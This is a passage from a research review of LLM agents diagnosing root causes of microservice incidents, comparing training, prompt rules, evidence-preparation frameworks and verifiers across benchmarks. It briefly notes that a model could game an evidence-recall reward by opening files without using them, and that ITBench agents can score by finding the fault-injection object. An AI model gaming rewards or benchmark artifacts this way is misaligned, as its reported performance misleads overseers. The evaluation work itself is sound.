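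The gains from training have not carried over well to other tasks. *DataTrace* also trained two models in a loop that kept choosing new tasks to target their current weaknesses, then tested them on the same 64 tasks as the seven models above. The stronger one, Qwen3.6-27B, went from 58.6% to 60.6% correct, and the unsupported share of its correct answers went from 13.3% to 13.0%. The 30-billion-parameter model stayed at 3.9% correct. Its unsupported share fell from 60% to 20%, but it had only five correct answers each time, so the number unsupported fell from three to one.

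The improvement was also unstable during training. In a six-round version of the loop, the unsupported share fell from 51% to 19% in the second round, rose to 48% in the third and ended at 33%. Accuracy on the tasks chosen for the loop was about 90% at the start and rose to 99%, so a model can get almost every answer right while its use of evidence fluctuates.

Even a stable gain in evidence recall might not reduce misreading much. The reward depends on which objects the model opened and whether it named the right cause. It can reduce incomplete exploration by training the model to look in the right places. It affects interpretation only indirectly, because a model that misreads the evidence will usually name the wrong cause and lose the reward. A model could also raise its recall by opening more files without using them.

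*DataTrace* defines a stricter measure, the share of the reference reasoning steps that the agent both carried out and justified, and suggests using it as a reward. This would come closer to rewarding correct interpretation if the judge of each justification could recognise a misreading. Another option is to change the evidence and see whether the diagnosis changes with it. For example, an agent that blames docker_006 because of its processor load should reconsider if it is shown a normal load. *DataTrace* reports only a small pilot of this idea, in which the researchers hid evidence from agents, and does not use it for training.

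## What changes to the prompt achieve

Usually only a model's developer can retrain it, but anyone who runs an agent can rewrite its prompt. Kim and colleagues concluded that prompting can't stop an agent from misreading data. Later experiments suggest that this depends on what the prompt contains. It helps to separate three kinds of content, illustrated here with the docker_006 incident:

- **Warnings** name mistakes to avoid, such as taking a symptom for the cause.
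- **Procedures** set the order of work, such as listing every anomalous component before choosing one.
- **Pattern knowledge** explains what particular readings mean. For example, if one pod is slow and its neighbours on the same machine are healthy, the fault is probably in the pod.

An agent can follow a warning or procedure exactly and still be unable to interpret a reading. Adding pattern knowledge to the prompt addresses this problem directly and has produced the best results so far.

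### Warnings and hypothesis templates

Kim and colleagues tested two prompts on Claude Sonnet 4, using 70 Bank incidents. One added a template that required the agent to state a hypothesis for each category of metric, which was meant to widen its search. The other described the most frequent failures, such as skipping network metrics or accepting the first anomaly as the cause, and told the agent to avoid them.

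The template led the agent to consider more hypotheses, including memory use, which it had previously ignored. But neither the template nor the warnings meaningfully improved the diagnoses. The agent kept misreading data "at comparable rates" with the template, and when given the warnings, it acknowledged the listed failures in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues conclude that misreading is a structural property of how the model generates text, and that fixing it requires a change to the architecture, such as adding a verifier.

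That conclusion goes well beyond a test of two prompts on one model. The template targeted incomplete exploration, so only the warnings were aimed directly at misreading. Kim and colleagues also don't publish misreading rates for either prompt, so readers can't tell how close "comparable" is. If the baseline was near Claude Sonnet 4's overall rate of 79.5%, a drop of ten percentage points over 70 runs would be hard to distinguish from chance.

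A steady rate per run could hide an improvement per step, because an agent that searches more widely has more results to misread. If the template had lengthened the average run from 15 steps to 22, a constant rate of 79.5% would mean the risk at each step had fallen from about 10% to 7%. Kim and colleagues don't report how long these runs were.

Claude Sonnet 4 was also a poor choice for detecting whether the prompt improved diagnoses. Kim and colleagues picked it because it was the least accurate of their five models. It had solved 4.4% of all Bank incidents. At that rate it would solve about three in 70, so even a prompt that doubled its success might have looked ineffective. Its code was also often faulty, and reading data more carefully doesn't help when the script has crashed. A stronger model might have made better use of the same warnings.

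### Asking for disconfirming evidence

The warning against accepting the first anomaly resembles advice that psychologists give people about confirmation bias. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested such advice on language models with a number game. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and has to discover the rule by proposing other triples, learning only whether each one fits. If the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the model suspects "increasing even numbers", it can keep proposing increasing even numbers and never find its mistake, because they all fit.

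One prompt told the model to make each new triple the opposite of the last in some respect. Another asked it to work out two complementary rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The six model configurations that reasoned at length before answering found the hidden rule in 42% of games with the ordinary prompt and in an average of 56% with the other two. For the five that answered directly, asking for opposites raised the success rate from 19% to 25%, but asking for complementary rules lowered it to 13%.

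*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), another set of rule-discovery games, helps explain why such prompts can work. Models less inclined to seek confirmation were much more likely to choose tests that refuted a wrong hypothesis (the rank correlation between confirmation bias and refutation rate was −0.94). Only about half of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests refuted a wrong hypothesis.

However, these games leave almost nothing to interpret, because the feedback is yes or no. Jhaveri and colleagues say that they study how models select evidence, not how they interpret it. Their findings therefore fit with those of Kim and colleagues, whose template also changed where the agent looked. In the docker_006 incident, a prompt of this kind might lead an agent that suspects the machine os_018 to check another pod on it, docker_002. The agent would still have to realise that docker_002's healthy figures count against its theory.

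A prompt could also let the agent answer that the cause can't be determined from the data. The prompt in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* doesn't allow this, because it states the number of causes and requires the agent to choose a component and a reason for each from fixed lists. The experiments below therefore can't show whether allowing the agent to abstain would reduce misreading.

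### A procedure that probably did harm

Gopal and Krishnan isolate the effect of a prompt much more cleanly than Kim and colleagues do. Ordinary code picks out the anomalous readings in advance, and every version of their GPT-5.2 agent gets the same readings, tools, background notes and lists of possible answers. Their main tests use 78 cases from one of Market's two deployments. The default prompt prescribes five steps:

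1. List every anomalous component with its readings and times.
2. Group the anomalies by component and time.
3. Identify the likely fault and start time for each group, without dismissing any.
4. Choose between the candidates, starting with the earliest.
5. Check the choice against the evidence.

The agent solved only 11 cases with the five steps, although they look sensible and much of their advice addresses the failures that Kim and colleagues describe. It solved 22 with a prompt to read all the evidence and use its own judgement instead. Xu and colleagues' original agent, running the same model, solved 13.

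Chance could still explain the difference between 11 and 22. On its own, the comparison has a p-value of 0.025, which would normally be significant. But Gopal and Krishnan compared the agent with and without the procedure in three settings, and each extra comparison raises the odds of a fluke. Their correction multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three, giving 0.074, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The other two comparisons also favored removing the procedure, but less strongly. Solved cases rose from 12 to 19 out of 70 on Market's other deployment, and from 28 to 33 out of 78 when the prompt also contained pattern knowledge. The five steps showed no sign of helping and probably did harm.

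Much of the harm seems to come from the fourth step's instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly, which also accounted for most of the error in the agent's start times. The rationale is that the earliest candidate can't have been caused by the others. This works when the window contains a single fault, but Gopal and Krishnan suspect that traces of earlier faults mislead the agent.

Suppose one fault starts at 09:22 and another at 09:48, and the question covers 09:30 to 10:00. The component that failed at 09:22 still shows abnormal readings at 09:30. These are the earliest anomalies in the window, so the instruction steers the agent towards that component and a start time of 09:30.

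The agent's answers fit this account. With the five steps, 53% of its start times fell exactly on the edge of the window, where none of the benchmark's faults begin. When Gopal and Krishnan deleted only the "earliest first" instruction, the share dropped to 15% and the agent solved 19 cases instead of 11. They ran this test once and did not include it in their corrected comparisons.

A prompt can therefore cause misreadings as well as prevent them. In the example, the anomalies at 09:30 are real, but the agent misinterprets them because it follows its instructions.

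Deleting one instruction had a slightly different effect from deleting the whole procedure. Removing all five steps fixed 14 cases and broke 3, while removing the single instruction fixed 11 and broke 3, and only 7 of the fixed cases were the same. Removing the procedure does not seem to have improved the agent's knowledge of fault types. On the other deployment, the agent got the start time right more often without the five steps (53% against 38%) but the reason less often (29% against 35%), though either difference could be due to chance.

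### Rules about what the data mean

To test whether pattern knowledge helps, Gopal and Krishnan had a model extract rules from their evidence audit of 70 cases, most of which the agent had got wrong. Every rule had to cite a specific reading, log entry or request trace. The model produced 429 candidate rules, grouped them by type of fault and merged them into 158. Under one candidate rule, the agent should blame heavy disk reading when a pod's file-system reads suddenly jump to extreme levels, even if the pod's processor load is also abnormal.

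The 70 cases came from one Market deployment, and the researchers tested the rules on the 78 cases from the other. The two deployments share a layout and a list of possible faults, but their component instances and incidents differ. The rules name almost no components, so the agent couldn't look up an answer in them.

| | Without the mined rules | With the mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| With the five steps | 11 of 78 (14.1%) | 28 of 78 (35.9%) |
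| Without the five steps | 22 of 78 (28.2%) | 33 of 78 (42.3%) |

Adding the rules to the default prompt fixed 19 cases and broke 2. The gain remains significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.008). Combining both changes gave the best result, 42.3%, but their gains were not additive. If they had been, the agent would have solved 39 cases.

One reason is that the rules partly correct errors caused by the procedure. Of the 158 rules, 37 concern how to set the start time or choose between candidates, and seven of those explicitly contradict the instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly. With the rules in the prompt, far fewer start times fell on the edge of the window, even though the bad instruction remained. The increase from 11 to 28 therefore overstates what knowledge of the data adds to a reasonable prompt. The increase from 22 to 33 is a fairer estimate, but its p-value is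 0.051 before any correction.

### Did the rules improve interpretation?

Gopal and Krishnan count solved cases rather than misreadings. Their closest measure of interpretation is whether the agent named the right type of fault, since every version had the same evidence. With the mined rules, it named 33 of 64 faults correctly, compared with 15 without them. The table shows five of the 15 fault types and includes results for rules the researchers wrote by hand with help from a coding assistant.

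| Fault | Past cases behind the mined rules | No rules | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy disk reading in a container | 8 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Corrupted network packets | 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| High processor load on a machine | 4 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Lost network packets | 2 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Resent network packets | 5 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

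The mined rules for lost packets came from only two past cases, which may have been too few to learn from. The hand-written rules identified three of the five lost-packet faults, so the evidence was probably available. The mined rules brought no improvement for the three fault types with one or two past cases. For the other twelve types, correct answers rose from 25% to 57%.

For resent packets, however, neither set of rules identified any of the nine faults, even though five past cases had yielded 15 rules. In the cartservice example described earlier, none of the readings extracted for the service measured resending. A rule can't help an agent recognise a signal that isn't in its evidence, though missing data may not explain all nine failures.

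The shippingservice case described earlier, from the first deployment, shows how a rule can correct a misreading. Without rules, the agent noted the disk activity only in words and blamed checkoutservice. The hand-written rules defined heavy disk reading as more than 100 megabytes per measurement, sustained over time. With that rule, the agent wrote down the figures for shippingservice, which ran to thousands of megabytes, rejected checkoutservice, whose brief bursts reached only about 31 megabytes, and got the case right. The evidence was the same both times, but the rule gave the agent a reason to compare the numbers. This is only an illustration, because the researchers wrote the rules using incidents from the same deployment, possibly including this one.

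Some evidence comes from a different system, a telecom agent that solved 29 of 51 incidents with hand-written rules, up from 18 without them. The researchers had studied about 24 of those incidents while writing the rules. When they excluded the 20 they could identify, the agent still improved from 7 to 16 out of 31.

Rules can also do harm. On Bank, the hand-written set fixed 22 cases but broke 10 that the agent had previously solved.

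### What the control shows

Gopal and Krishnan tested whether any long document about faults might have helped by making the agent think harder about the possible answers. They had the same model write rules from only the list of faults and the names of the metrics, without measurements or past cases. With these rules in place of the mined ones, the agent solved 15 of 78 cases (19.2%), four more than with no rules and 13 fewer than with the mined rules.

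The control rules contained what the model could already guess about how such faults should look, and some of those guesses were wrong for this system. For 7 of the 15 fault types, the main signal recommended in the rules was a metric that never registered as anomalous in the data the agent received. With these rules, the agent could often find the right component, but it solved none of the 11 cases that required both a reason and a start time.

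The control suggests that GPT-5.2 mainly lacked information about how particular faults appear in this telemetry, which it could not infer from the metrics' names. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the mined rules help, because the difference between the mined rules and the control has a p-value of 0.06 after correction. The researchers also ran each version only once, except for one repeated test in which a single case changed.

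### The same rules in a different framework

In *RCAFlow*, Gao, Cai and Yang (2026) removed written knowledge from an agent. Their framework converts troubleshooting documents into workflows, and a planner looks up the relevant one for each part of a diagnosis. They built the workflow knowledge base from the rule file that comes with Xu and colleagues' OpenRCA agent. The table shows the rates of fully correct diagnoses with DeepSeek-V3.

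| | Bank | Market | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAFlow | 40.4% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| RCAFlow without its knowledge base | 12.5% | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Original OpenRCA agent with its rule file | 7.4% | 5.4% | 5.9% |

RCAFlow solved 130 incidents with its knowledge base and roughly 90 fewer without it. But the knowledge base contains workflows and tool descriptions as well as rules, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of pattern knowledge alone. The framework relies on the workflows for planning, so it might do badly without them even if the model interpreted every reading correctly.

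The bottom row of the table shows that the original agent solved far fewer incidents than RCAFlow, even though it had the rules that RCAFlow's knowledge base came from. RCAFlow looks up the relevant guidance when a step needs it, uses prepared tools and summarises their results. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but the rules alone clearly weren't enough.

Frameworks can also enforce a procedure. *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses standard operating procedures to constrain what its agents do. When Gao and colleagues reproduced that system with DeepSeek-V3, it solved 27.2% of Bank incidents. Gopal and Krishnan tested only one procedure, written into a prompt, and it contained an instruction that suited the data badly, so their results don't show that procedures are useless.

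Gao and colleagues also added a few operating procedures to RCAFlow, and it solved eight more incidents across the three systems. Four of those were on Bank, where regenerating the workflows alone changed the score by up to six incidents, so the gain could easily be noise.

### Replaying part of a successful run

Another approach shows the agent good work instead of describing it. Ríos-García and colleagues started scientific agents partway through an earlier run of the same task. They replayed either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two, rerunning the tool calls so that the results were real. The agent then continued as though it had done the replayed steps itself.

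When the task was to build a machine-learning model, giving agents one or two steps from a successful run improved their success rate. On harder tasks, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra or the metal ions in a solution, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. By that point the earlier agent had probably done most of the interpretation, so the new agent had little left to interpret.

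Failed runs had the opposite effect. When agents on the molecule and ion tasks received the late steps of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less. Evidently, they rarely abandoned a bad line of reasoning once it was in their own record. A root-cause agent could do the same after an early misreading.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that even this extreme form of help can't repair the model's reasoning. But unlike a set of rules, a replayed run shows what one agent did with one sample, and the early steps may contain no general lesson about what the results mean. A guide to which ions produce which colours and precipitates would be closer to the mined rules. The longer tool descriptions that made so little difference in the same study explained how to use the tools, not how to interpret a particular result.

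### When a prompt is enough

The prompts that failed were mostly general instructions to reason better, whereas the mined rules gave the agent specific information about the data that it didn't have. Such rules can help only if the relevant reading is in the agent's evidence and similar faults have occurred often enough for someone to learn the pattern. No mined rule would cover a new type of fault, and in most cases no hand-written rule would either. The rules could also go out of date when engineers change the system or its metrics.

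Adding the mined rules is still a prompt-level change, because the tools, roles and flow of data stayed the same. The only additions were the rules document and a few passages that refer to the rules. Neither of Kim and colleagues' prompts contained this kind of knowledge, so their claim that prompting can't solve the problem is too broad, at least if better diagnoses from the same evidence reflect better reading.

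To produce the rules, however, Gopal and Krishnan needed 70 past cases with known causes, code to extract the anomalies, and a model that compared the agent's reasoning with the right answers. This is closer to preparing training data than to rewording a prompt, although the result is a document that engineers can read and correct. A team without diagnosed incidents can't do it, and the control suggests that rules the model writes from general knowledge are a poor substitute.

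The rules were also easier to apply because a framework had already found the anomalous readings. In Xu and colleagues' framework, the agent would have to write working code and look at the right metric before a rule about disk reads could help. A direct test of Kim and colleagues' conclusion would add the mined rules to Xu and colleagues' framework and count the misreadings before and after.

Some of this knowledge can be kept outside the prompt. Wang and colleagues list the faults that each kind of abnormal reading can indicate, and ordinary code uses the list to label the evidence before the model receives it.

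## Changing what the model is given to read

In Wang and colleagues' EviRCA framework, ordinary code does more than label the evidence. Other researchers have passed fuller reports between roles, used code to decide which component the model examines next, or redesigned the telemetry. All these changes act before the model interprets anything. They can remove opportunities to misread data, but also evidence that the model needed.

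### How EviRCA prepares the evidence

EviRCA first computes a baseline for every metric of every component from the whole day's readings, so that a short fault stands out against the component's normal behaviour. It then sorts the metrics by the shape of their data, because a test that suits one shape fails on another.

| Shape | Typical readings | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | Almost no variation | Discards the series |
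| Saturated | Always near the top of the range | Flags the series and looks for other evidence |
| Low baseline | Near zero, with occasional spikes | Requires a minimum absolute size as well as a large relative jump |
| Normal | Varies around a typical level | Looks for a sustained departure from that level |

An anomaly counts only if it is large and lasts for several readings in a row. The minimum size for low-baseline series keeps a tiny rise from zero from looking enormous. The saturated category covers cases like Mysql02, the database in Traversal's complaint, where no upper threshold could reveal a fault.

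Other detectors search the request traces for failed or slow calls and the logs for bursts of messages. For example, a burst of garbage-collection messages, which record a program freeing memory, can reveal a memory shortage that doesn't show up in the metrics.

The code writes each finding on an "evidence card". Each card covers one component and one type of resource, and lists when the anomaly began, the metrics that support it and all the faults that could explain it.

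Next, the code groups the cards. If several pods on one machine slow down together, it adds a card for the machine. If a pod slows down while its neighbours stay healthy, as docker_006 did, the code keeps the card for that pod. If all the pods of one service show the same anomaly, the code replaces their cards with a single card for the service. If no reading crosses the threshold, the code passes on the readings that came closest and marks them as weak leads.

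The model starts work only after that. Its eight predefined tools let it list the cards, look at a metric over time, rank services by latency, read sample log lines and submit an answer, among other things. It can't write code. Its guidance is to compare the sizes of anomalies, follow the chain of calls back towards the source, and reject leads whose timing doesn't match the golden signal. The start time in its answer comes from a card, so the model doesn't have to calculate it.

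Someone also has to write a description of each new system once, which Wang and colleagues call an adapter. The adapter covers the file layout, which pods run on which machines, and which faults each kind of reading can indicate. It can also include a short paragraph of advice for the model.

### Scores and ablations

Wang and colleagues compared EviRCA with two baselines, testing each method with the same two models. The first baseline was Xu and colleagues' original agent. The second, Oracle Sampling, makes a single call to the model and gives it a sample of readings from only the metrics that engineers had chosen as the most useful. The table shows the percentage of incidents with a fully correct answer.

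| Method and model | Bank | Telecom | Market | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EviRCA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.2 | 62.7 | 29.7 | 43.9 |
| EviRCA, Qwen3.7-Plus | 47.8 | 56.9 | 28.4 | 40.6 |
| Original agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.6 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| Original agent, Qwen3.7-Plus | 22.1 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 13.4 |
| Oracle Sampling, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.5 | 19.6 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| Oracle Sampling, Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.6 | 29.4 | 15.5 | 15.2 |

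With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, EviRCA also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens than the original agent and finished 3 to 20 times faster. It used between 48,000 and 102,000 tokens per incident, depending on the system, while the original agent used 1.2 to 1.5 million.

The Oracle Sampling results suggest that pointing a model to the right metrics isn't enough. EviRCA also labels which readings are abnormal and when the abnormality began, judged against a full day of data. But Oracle Sampling supplies only a sample of the readings, which may leave out the decisive minute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the labels.

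Here too, higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less misreading, because EviRCA also removes the agent's faulty code, most of its chances to get the time zone wrong, and much of its searching.

Wang and colleagues removed one part of EviRCA at a time and found that the benefit of each part depends heavily on the system being diagnosed. On Telecom, removing the request traces lowered performance by 45.1 percentage points, and removing the grouping by host and service lowered it by 37.3. A faulty machine there often has normal metrics, and the only sign of the fault is slow pods, so EviRCA needs the traces to detect the slow pods and the grouping to connect them to the machine. On Bank, removing the traces lowered performance by only 3.7 points.

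Removing the written advice for each system lowered EviRCA's score by 11.8 points (six incidents) on Telecom, raised it by 0.7 points (one incident) on Bank, and made no difference on Market. Even without the advice, EviRCA solved about 51% of Telecom incidents, far more than either baseline. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the architecture rather than from tuning the prompt.

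That conclusion is convincing for the paragraph of advice, but the test left in place the general guidance and the list of faults that each kind of reading can indicate. The list describes how faults appear in the data, much like the rules that Gopal and Krishnan put in a prompt, except that code applies it. The ablation therefore doesn't show that the structure would work as well without that knowledge.

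### Invented data and wrong judgements

In Wang and colleagues' design, every reading on a card comes from code that ran on the telemetry, so the model cannot add hallucinated data points to the evidence. The model could still misquote a card in its reasoning, although they say it can no longer hallucinate data points.

Models still misjudge good evidence. As described earlier, the right component was already in the evidence in most of EviRCA's failures on single faults. The two models' failures also overlapped heavily on every system (81% on Bank and 86% on Telecom and Market), so replacing one model with the other would fix few errors. Riddell and colleagues' agents, which also worked from ready-made alerts, often drew unsupported conclusions even though they had to justify every tool call.

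Code can also misinterpret data. When it marks a reading as abnormal, or limits which faults the reading could indicate, it is already interpreting the data. If the rule it uses is wrong, the model can read the card correctly and still reach the wrong answer. But the code makes the same mistake every time, so an engineer can find the rule and fix it.

### A fuller report from the executor

Kim and colleagues made a much smaller change. They let the controller see the executor's code and complete output, including any error messages, as well as its summary. The executor also receives part of the previous output and the overall goal.

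Communication failures fell by about 15 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 14 with GPT-5 mini, and by less with the other two models. Each step used about a quarter more tokens, but the agents needed fewer steps (9.2 per run instead of 11.9), so runs took 22% less time.

The effect on diagnoses is much less clear. Out of about 41 Bank incidents, the number of fully correct answers rose from 0 to 2 with GPT-5 mini, from 1 to 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2 to 3 with Solar Pro 2.

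Changes this small could easily be luck. If the fuller exchange made no difference, an incident whose outcome changed would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. GPT-5 mini had two changes, both improvements, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The three models together had a net gain of five, which at best means five improvements and no losses. Five changes would all go the same way by chance one time in 16. With six improvements and one loss, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Kim and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 also improved, which strengthens the case a little, but they don't give its numbers.

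The baseline is also oddly low. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19.9% of all Bank incidents in the main study. At that rate, it would have solved about eight of these 41, but it solved one, and only three with the fuller exchange. These incidents may have been unusually hard. If the researchers chose them because agents had failed on them before, some improvement would be likely on any second attempt.

This experiment did not target misreading. Seeing the raw output could help a controller detect errors in a summary, but it would also give the controller more material to misinterpret.

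### Letting code direct the search

In EviRCA, the model still selects which cards and components to look at. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives that job to code as well. Its system, EoG, starts from the components that have raised alerts and works through a graph of the dependencies between components. At each component, the model reads only the local evidence and what the agent has concluded about the neighbours. It then labels the component healthy, the origin of the trouble, a symptom, or undecided.

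If a component's label changes, the code sends the new label to the neighbouring components and has the model reconsider them. Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a database that runs out of memory during a flash sale. The model first labels the database as the origin, which looks reasonable given its error messages. When the model revisits the database with traffic figures that show a 30% rise in requests, it relabels the database as a symptom. The code then takes the model back along the chain of services to the one where the extra traffic began.

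Jha and colleagues ran EoG three times on each of 35 incidents from ITBench, a set of Kubernetes incidents related to the benchmark described earlier. The table shows recall (the share of true causes found), counting only causes the agent found in at least two of the three runs.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReAct agent | 11.4% | 74.3% | 28.6% |
| ReAct agent told to follow EoG's procedure | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
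| EoG without reconsidering labels | 82.9% | 85.7% | 77.1% |
| Full EoG | 88.6% | 94.3% | 88.6% |

The same procedure worked when code carried it out but not when it was only an instruction. Jha and colleagues say this is because a model can't reliably keep track of the search, pass messages and reason about causes all at once. This is some of the clearest evidence that a structural change can do what a prompt can't. Gemini 3 Flash's result looks odd, though. With the procedure in its prompt, it found the cause at least once in about 71% of incidents. If its three runs were equally reliable, it should have succeeded twice in roughly a quarter of the incidents by chance, but it never did. Some of the runs may have failed for technical reasons.

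The headline result, a sevenfold average improvement, also depends heavily on weak baselines. It averages four models' ratios of EoG's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to the ordinary agent's. The ratio was about 14 for GPT-OSS 120B, which hardly ever succeeded as an ordinary agent, but only 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. EoG also read more input than the ordinary agent with every model except Gemini 3 Flash, so directing the search doesn't always reduce how much a model reads.

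Jha and colleagues found that their ordinary agents seldom ignored evidence they had retrieved, and they conclude that the bottleneck is finding evidence rather than reasoning about it, while Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite. Both could be right about their own systems. The ordinary agents had to find the evidence themselves, whereas EviRCA's model receives it, so its remaining errors are mostly errors of judgement. The incidents also differ, since a changed setting may be easy to recognise once an agent opens the right file, but many OpenRCA incidents require choosing between several similar anomalies.

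*Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (Kuvshinova and Jin, 2026) gives a reason for caution about results from ITBench. Its agent also searches a graph, and on 19 incidents the F1 score rose from 0.684 for an earlier version to 0.947 for the improved one. Nearly all of that improvement depended on hints in the prompt about particular kinds of fault. When Kuvshinova and Jin removed the hints, the score fell to 0.696.

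The remaining gains were concentrated in incidents where the correct answer was the object that the testers had used to inject the fault. The agent can find that object in the graph, but a real outage has no such object. Jha and colleagues' final prompt also lists fault injections among the possible root causes. Their ordinary agent could have used the same shortcut, so it doesn't explain EoG's advantage, but the scores may overstate how well EoG would handle a real outage.

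Some frameworks leave more of the search to the model. *PRAXIS* (2025) traces incidents into program code. The model chooses each move through a graph of the program but reads only the code near its current position. *GALA* (2026) first ranks the likely causes. Its agents then investigate those candidates, and also their neighbours if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Telemetry designed for agents

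*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that systems record typed facts instead of ordinary logs, which contain a lot of repeated text written for people. These facts are changes of state, measurements, relationships between components, and periodic snapshots. For example, a record could show that the payments service went from "Ready" to "Degraded", with one of its three copies running, because a program kept crashing.

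An agent can read these records as compact rows, or through a gateway that adds related components and any rule violations, such as a missing copy of a service. In tests by He and Yu on 120 injected faults, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score was 0.867 with standard structured logs, 0.902 with the compact rows and 0.953 with the gateway. The gateway also cut the tokens per incident from 34,180 to 3,820.

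The increase from 0.867 to 0.902 better measures what the format contributes, because the gateway does part of the diagnosis itself. In the payments example, its report lists the crashing pod under "causal".

Each result also comes with a receipt that shows whether the records for that period are complete. The receipt is meant to keep agents from treating missing data as a sign of health or of failure. In 60 tests, He and Yu asked agents whether a healthy service had suffered a fault while something nearby was failing. Agents wrongly suspected the service in 26.7% of cases with conventional telemetry and in none with the new design. When the researchers deliberately dropped data in another 30 trials, the receipt showed the problem every time.

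The results are promising, but the zero mostly shows that code can answer a question about completeness, which left the model little to interpret. Even a complete receipt covers only what the system was set up to record. The experiment used models from 2024, artificial faults and the researchers' own system. An organisation would have to change how its software reports events to use the design.

### What preparation can hide

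The model can't use evidence that never reaches it. EviRCA requires an anomaly to last for several readings, so it discards very brief faults. In the Market network incidents it failed to solve, its code had usually missed the true component. The model can request a component's other metrics, but it has little reason to request the right one when no card points to it. In one of Kuvshinova and Jin's trials on a live system, the agent opened the right component but failed because the tool cut off its output before the incorrect setting that had caused the fault.

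In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the broader idea of controlling what a model reads. They compared five published diagnostic agents with three simple setups on 90 incidents from eight public collections. One setup lets the model query the telemetry, another is the general coding agent Codex, and the third sends the model prepared evidence in a single call. Averaged over three models, Codex named the right component first in 77% of cases, the single call in 65%, and the best published agent in 53%.

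The published agents often follow fixed procedures that determine what they read. Flow-of-Action, for example, doesn't read the logs if the procedure it selects has no step for doing so. In one of the incidents, the decisive evidence was in a log, which showed that a shopping cart service's refused connections to the inventory service had risen from 43 to 609 and its successful stock checks had dropped from 3,205 to zero. The model that received everything in a single call cited those lines and correctly identified the inventory service as the cause.

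This is evidence against prescribing a narrow investigation, but not against preparing evidence, because the single call also relied on code to select the metrics that had changed and to condense the logs. Its package was broad, with 136 items in this incident, and it included raw readings. Bi and colleagues left EviRCA out of the comparison because it needs manual work for each system. Their scores also aren't comparable with EviRCA's, because they scored only the component and excluded incidents with several faults or no visible evidence.

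Other studies also support giving models more freedom. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026), Bi and colleagues report that general coding agents did better than specialised ones on OpenRCA. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), Lu, Fang and colleagues compared nine frameworks and found that the four general-purpose ones performed best. The five specialised ones included *OpsAgent* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which, like EviRCA, converts telemetry into structured text before a model reads it.

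But the general-purpose agents still misread evidence, even though they could search freely. In the failed runs that Lu and colleagues examined, agents repeatedly misinterpreted evidence, left evidence out and reasoned without support. The mix of errors varied more between frameworks than between models in the same framework. This supports Kim and colleagues' view that the framework shapes how agents fail, although it concerns the mix of errors rather than how often agents misread.

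## Checking the interpretation with a separate verifier

An agent can misinterpret evidence no matter how it obtained it, so another remedy is to check its conclusions before accepting them. Kim and colleagues recommend "verification modules that cross-check agent interpretations against raw data", but leave building one to future work. They recommend a verifier because their prompts failed, and they have no evidence that one would work.

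The closest evidence comes from studies involving spreadsheets, satellite images and research reports. Most of the verifiers in those studies check for wrong calculations or faulty tool outputs, which are easier to detect than a wrong claim about why a service failed.

### The verification loop

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes verification as a loop in which the system acts, observes the result independently, compares it with what the task required and corrects any discrepancy. In data analysis, the result to check is a conclusion, which usually contains several claims.

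Suppose an agent working on the docker_006 incident concludes that the machine os_018 ran short of processor time and slowed down docker_006. A verifier could check this as follows:

1. Split the conclusion into claims: os_018 had a raised load, docker_006 runs on os_018, docker_006 was slow, and a shortage on os_018 made it slow.
2. Fetch the relevant telemetry with new queries, without relying on the agent's account of it.
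3. Compare each claim with the data. The load, the location and the slowness are all as the agent described. But a shortage on os_018 should also have slowed docker_002, which was healthy.
4. Send the conclusion back to the agent with the figures for docker_002, and reject it if the agent can't repair it.

Dastidar considers independent observation the most important part, because the process that produced an error often can't detect it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at automated research, similarly recommends checking raw logs and data instead of a model's summary, since models tend to mistake errors for meaningful results. In the OpenRCA framework, a verifier that read only the executor's summaries would miss whatever the executor had left out.

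### What can settle a claim

A verifier needs a source of truth to compare the agent's claim with. The quality of that source depends on the claim.

| Type of claim | Example | Source of truth | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The processor load of docker_006 passed its 99th percentile at 04:19 | A recalculation from the telemetry | The number is right but belongs to another component or period |
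| Pattern | The load stayed high after 04:19 | A test in code | The test defines "stayed high" badly |
| Cause | A processor fault in docker_006 slowed the service | Evidence that rules out the rival explanations | The true explanation is not among the rivals considered |

Values are the easiest to check, but a plausible number can still be matched to the wrong item. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, give the example of a tool that correctly reports the highest revenue of any store, $450,000, but attributes it to Store A instead of Store B. The number would pass a check on its size, so the verifier has to check the table to confirm which store it belongs to.

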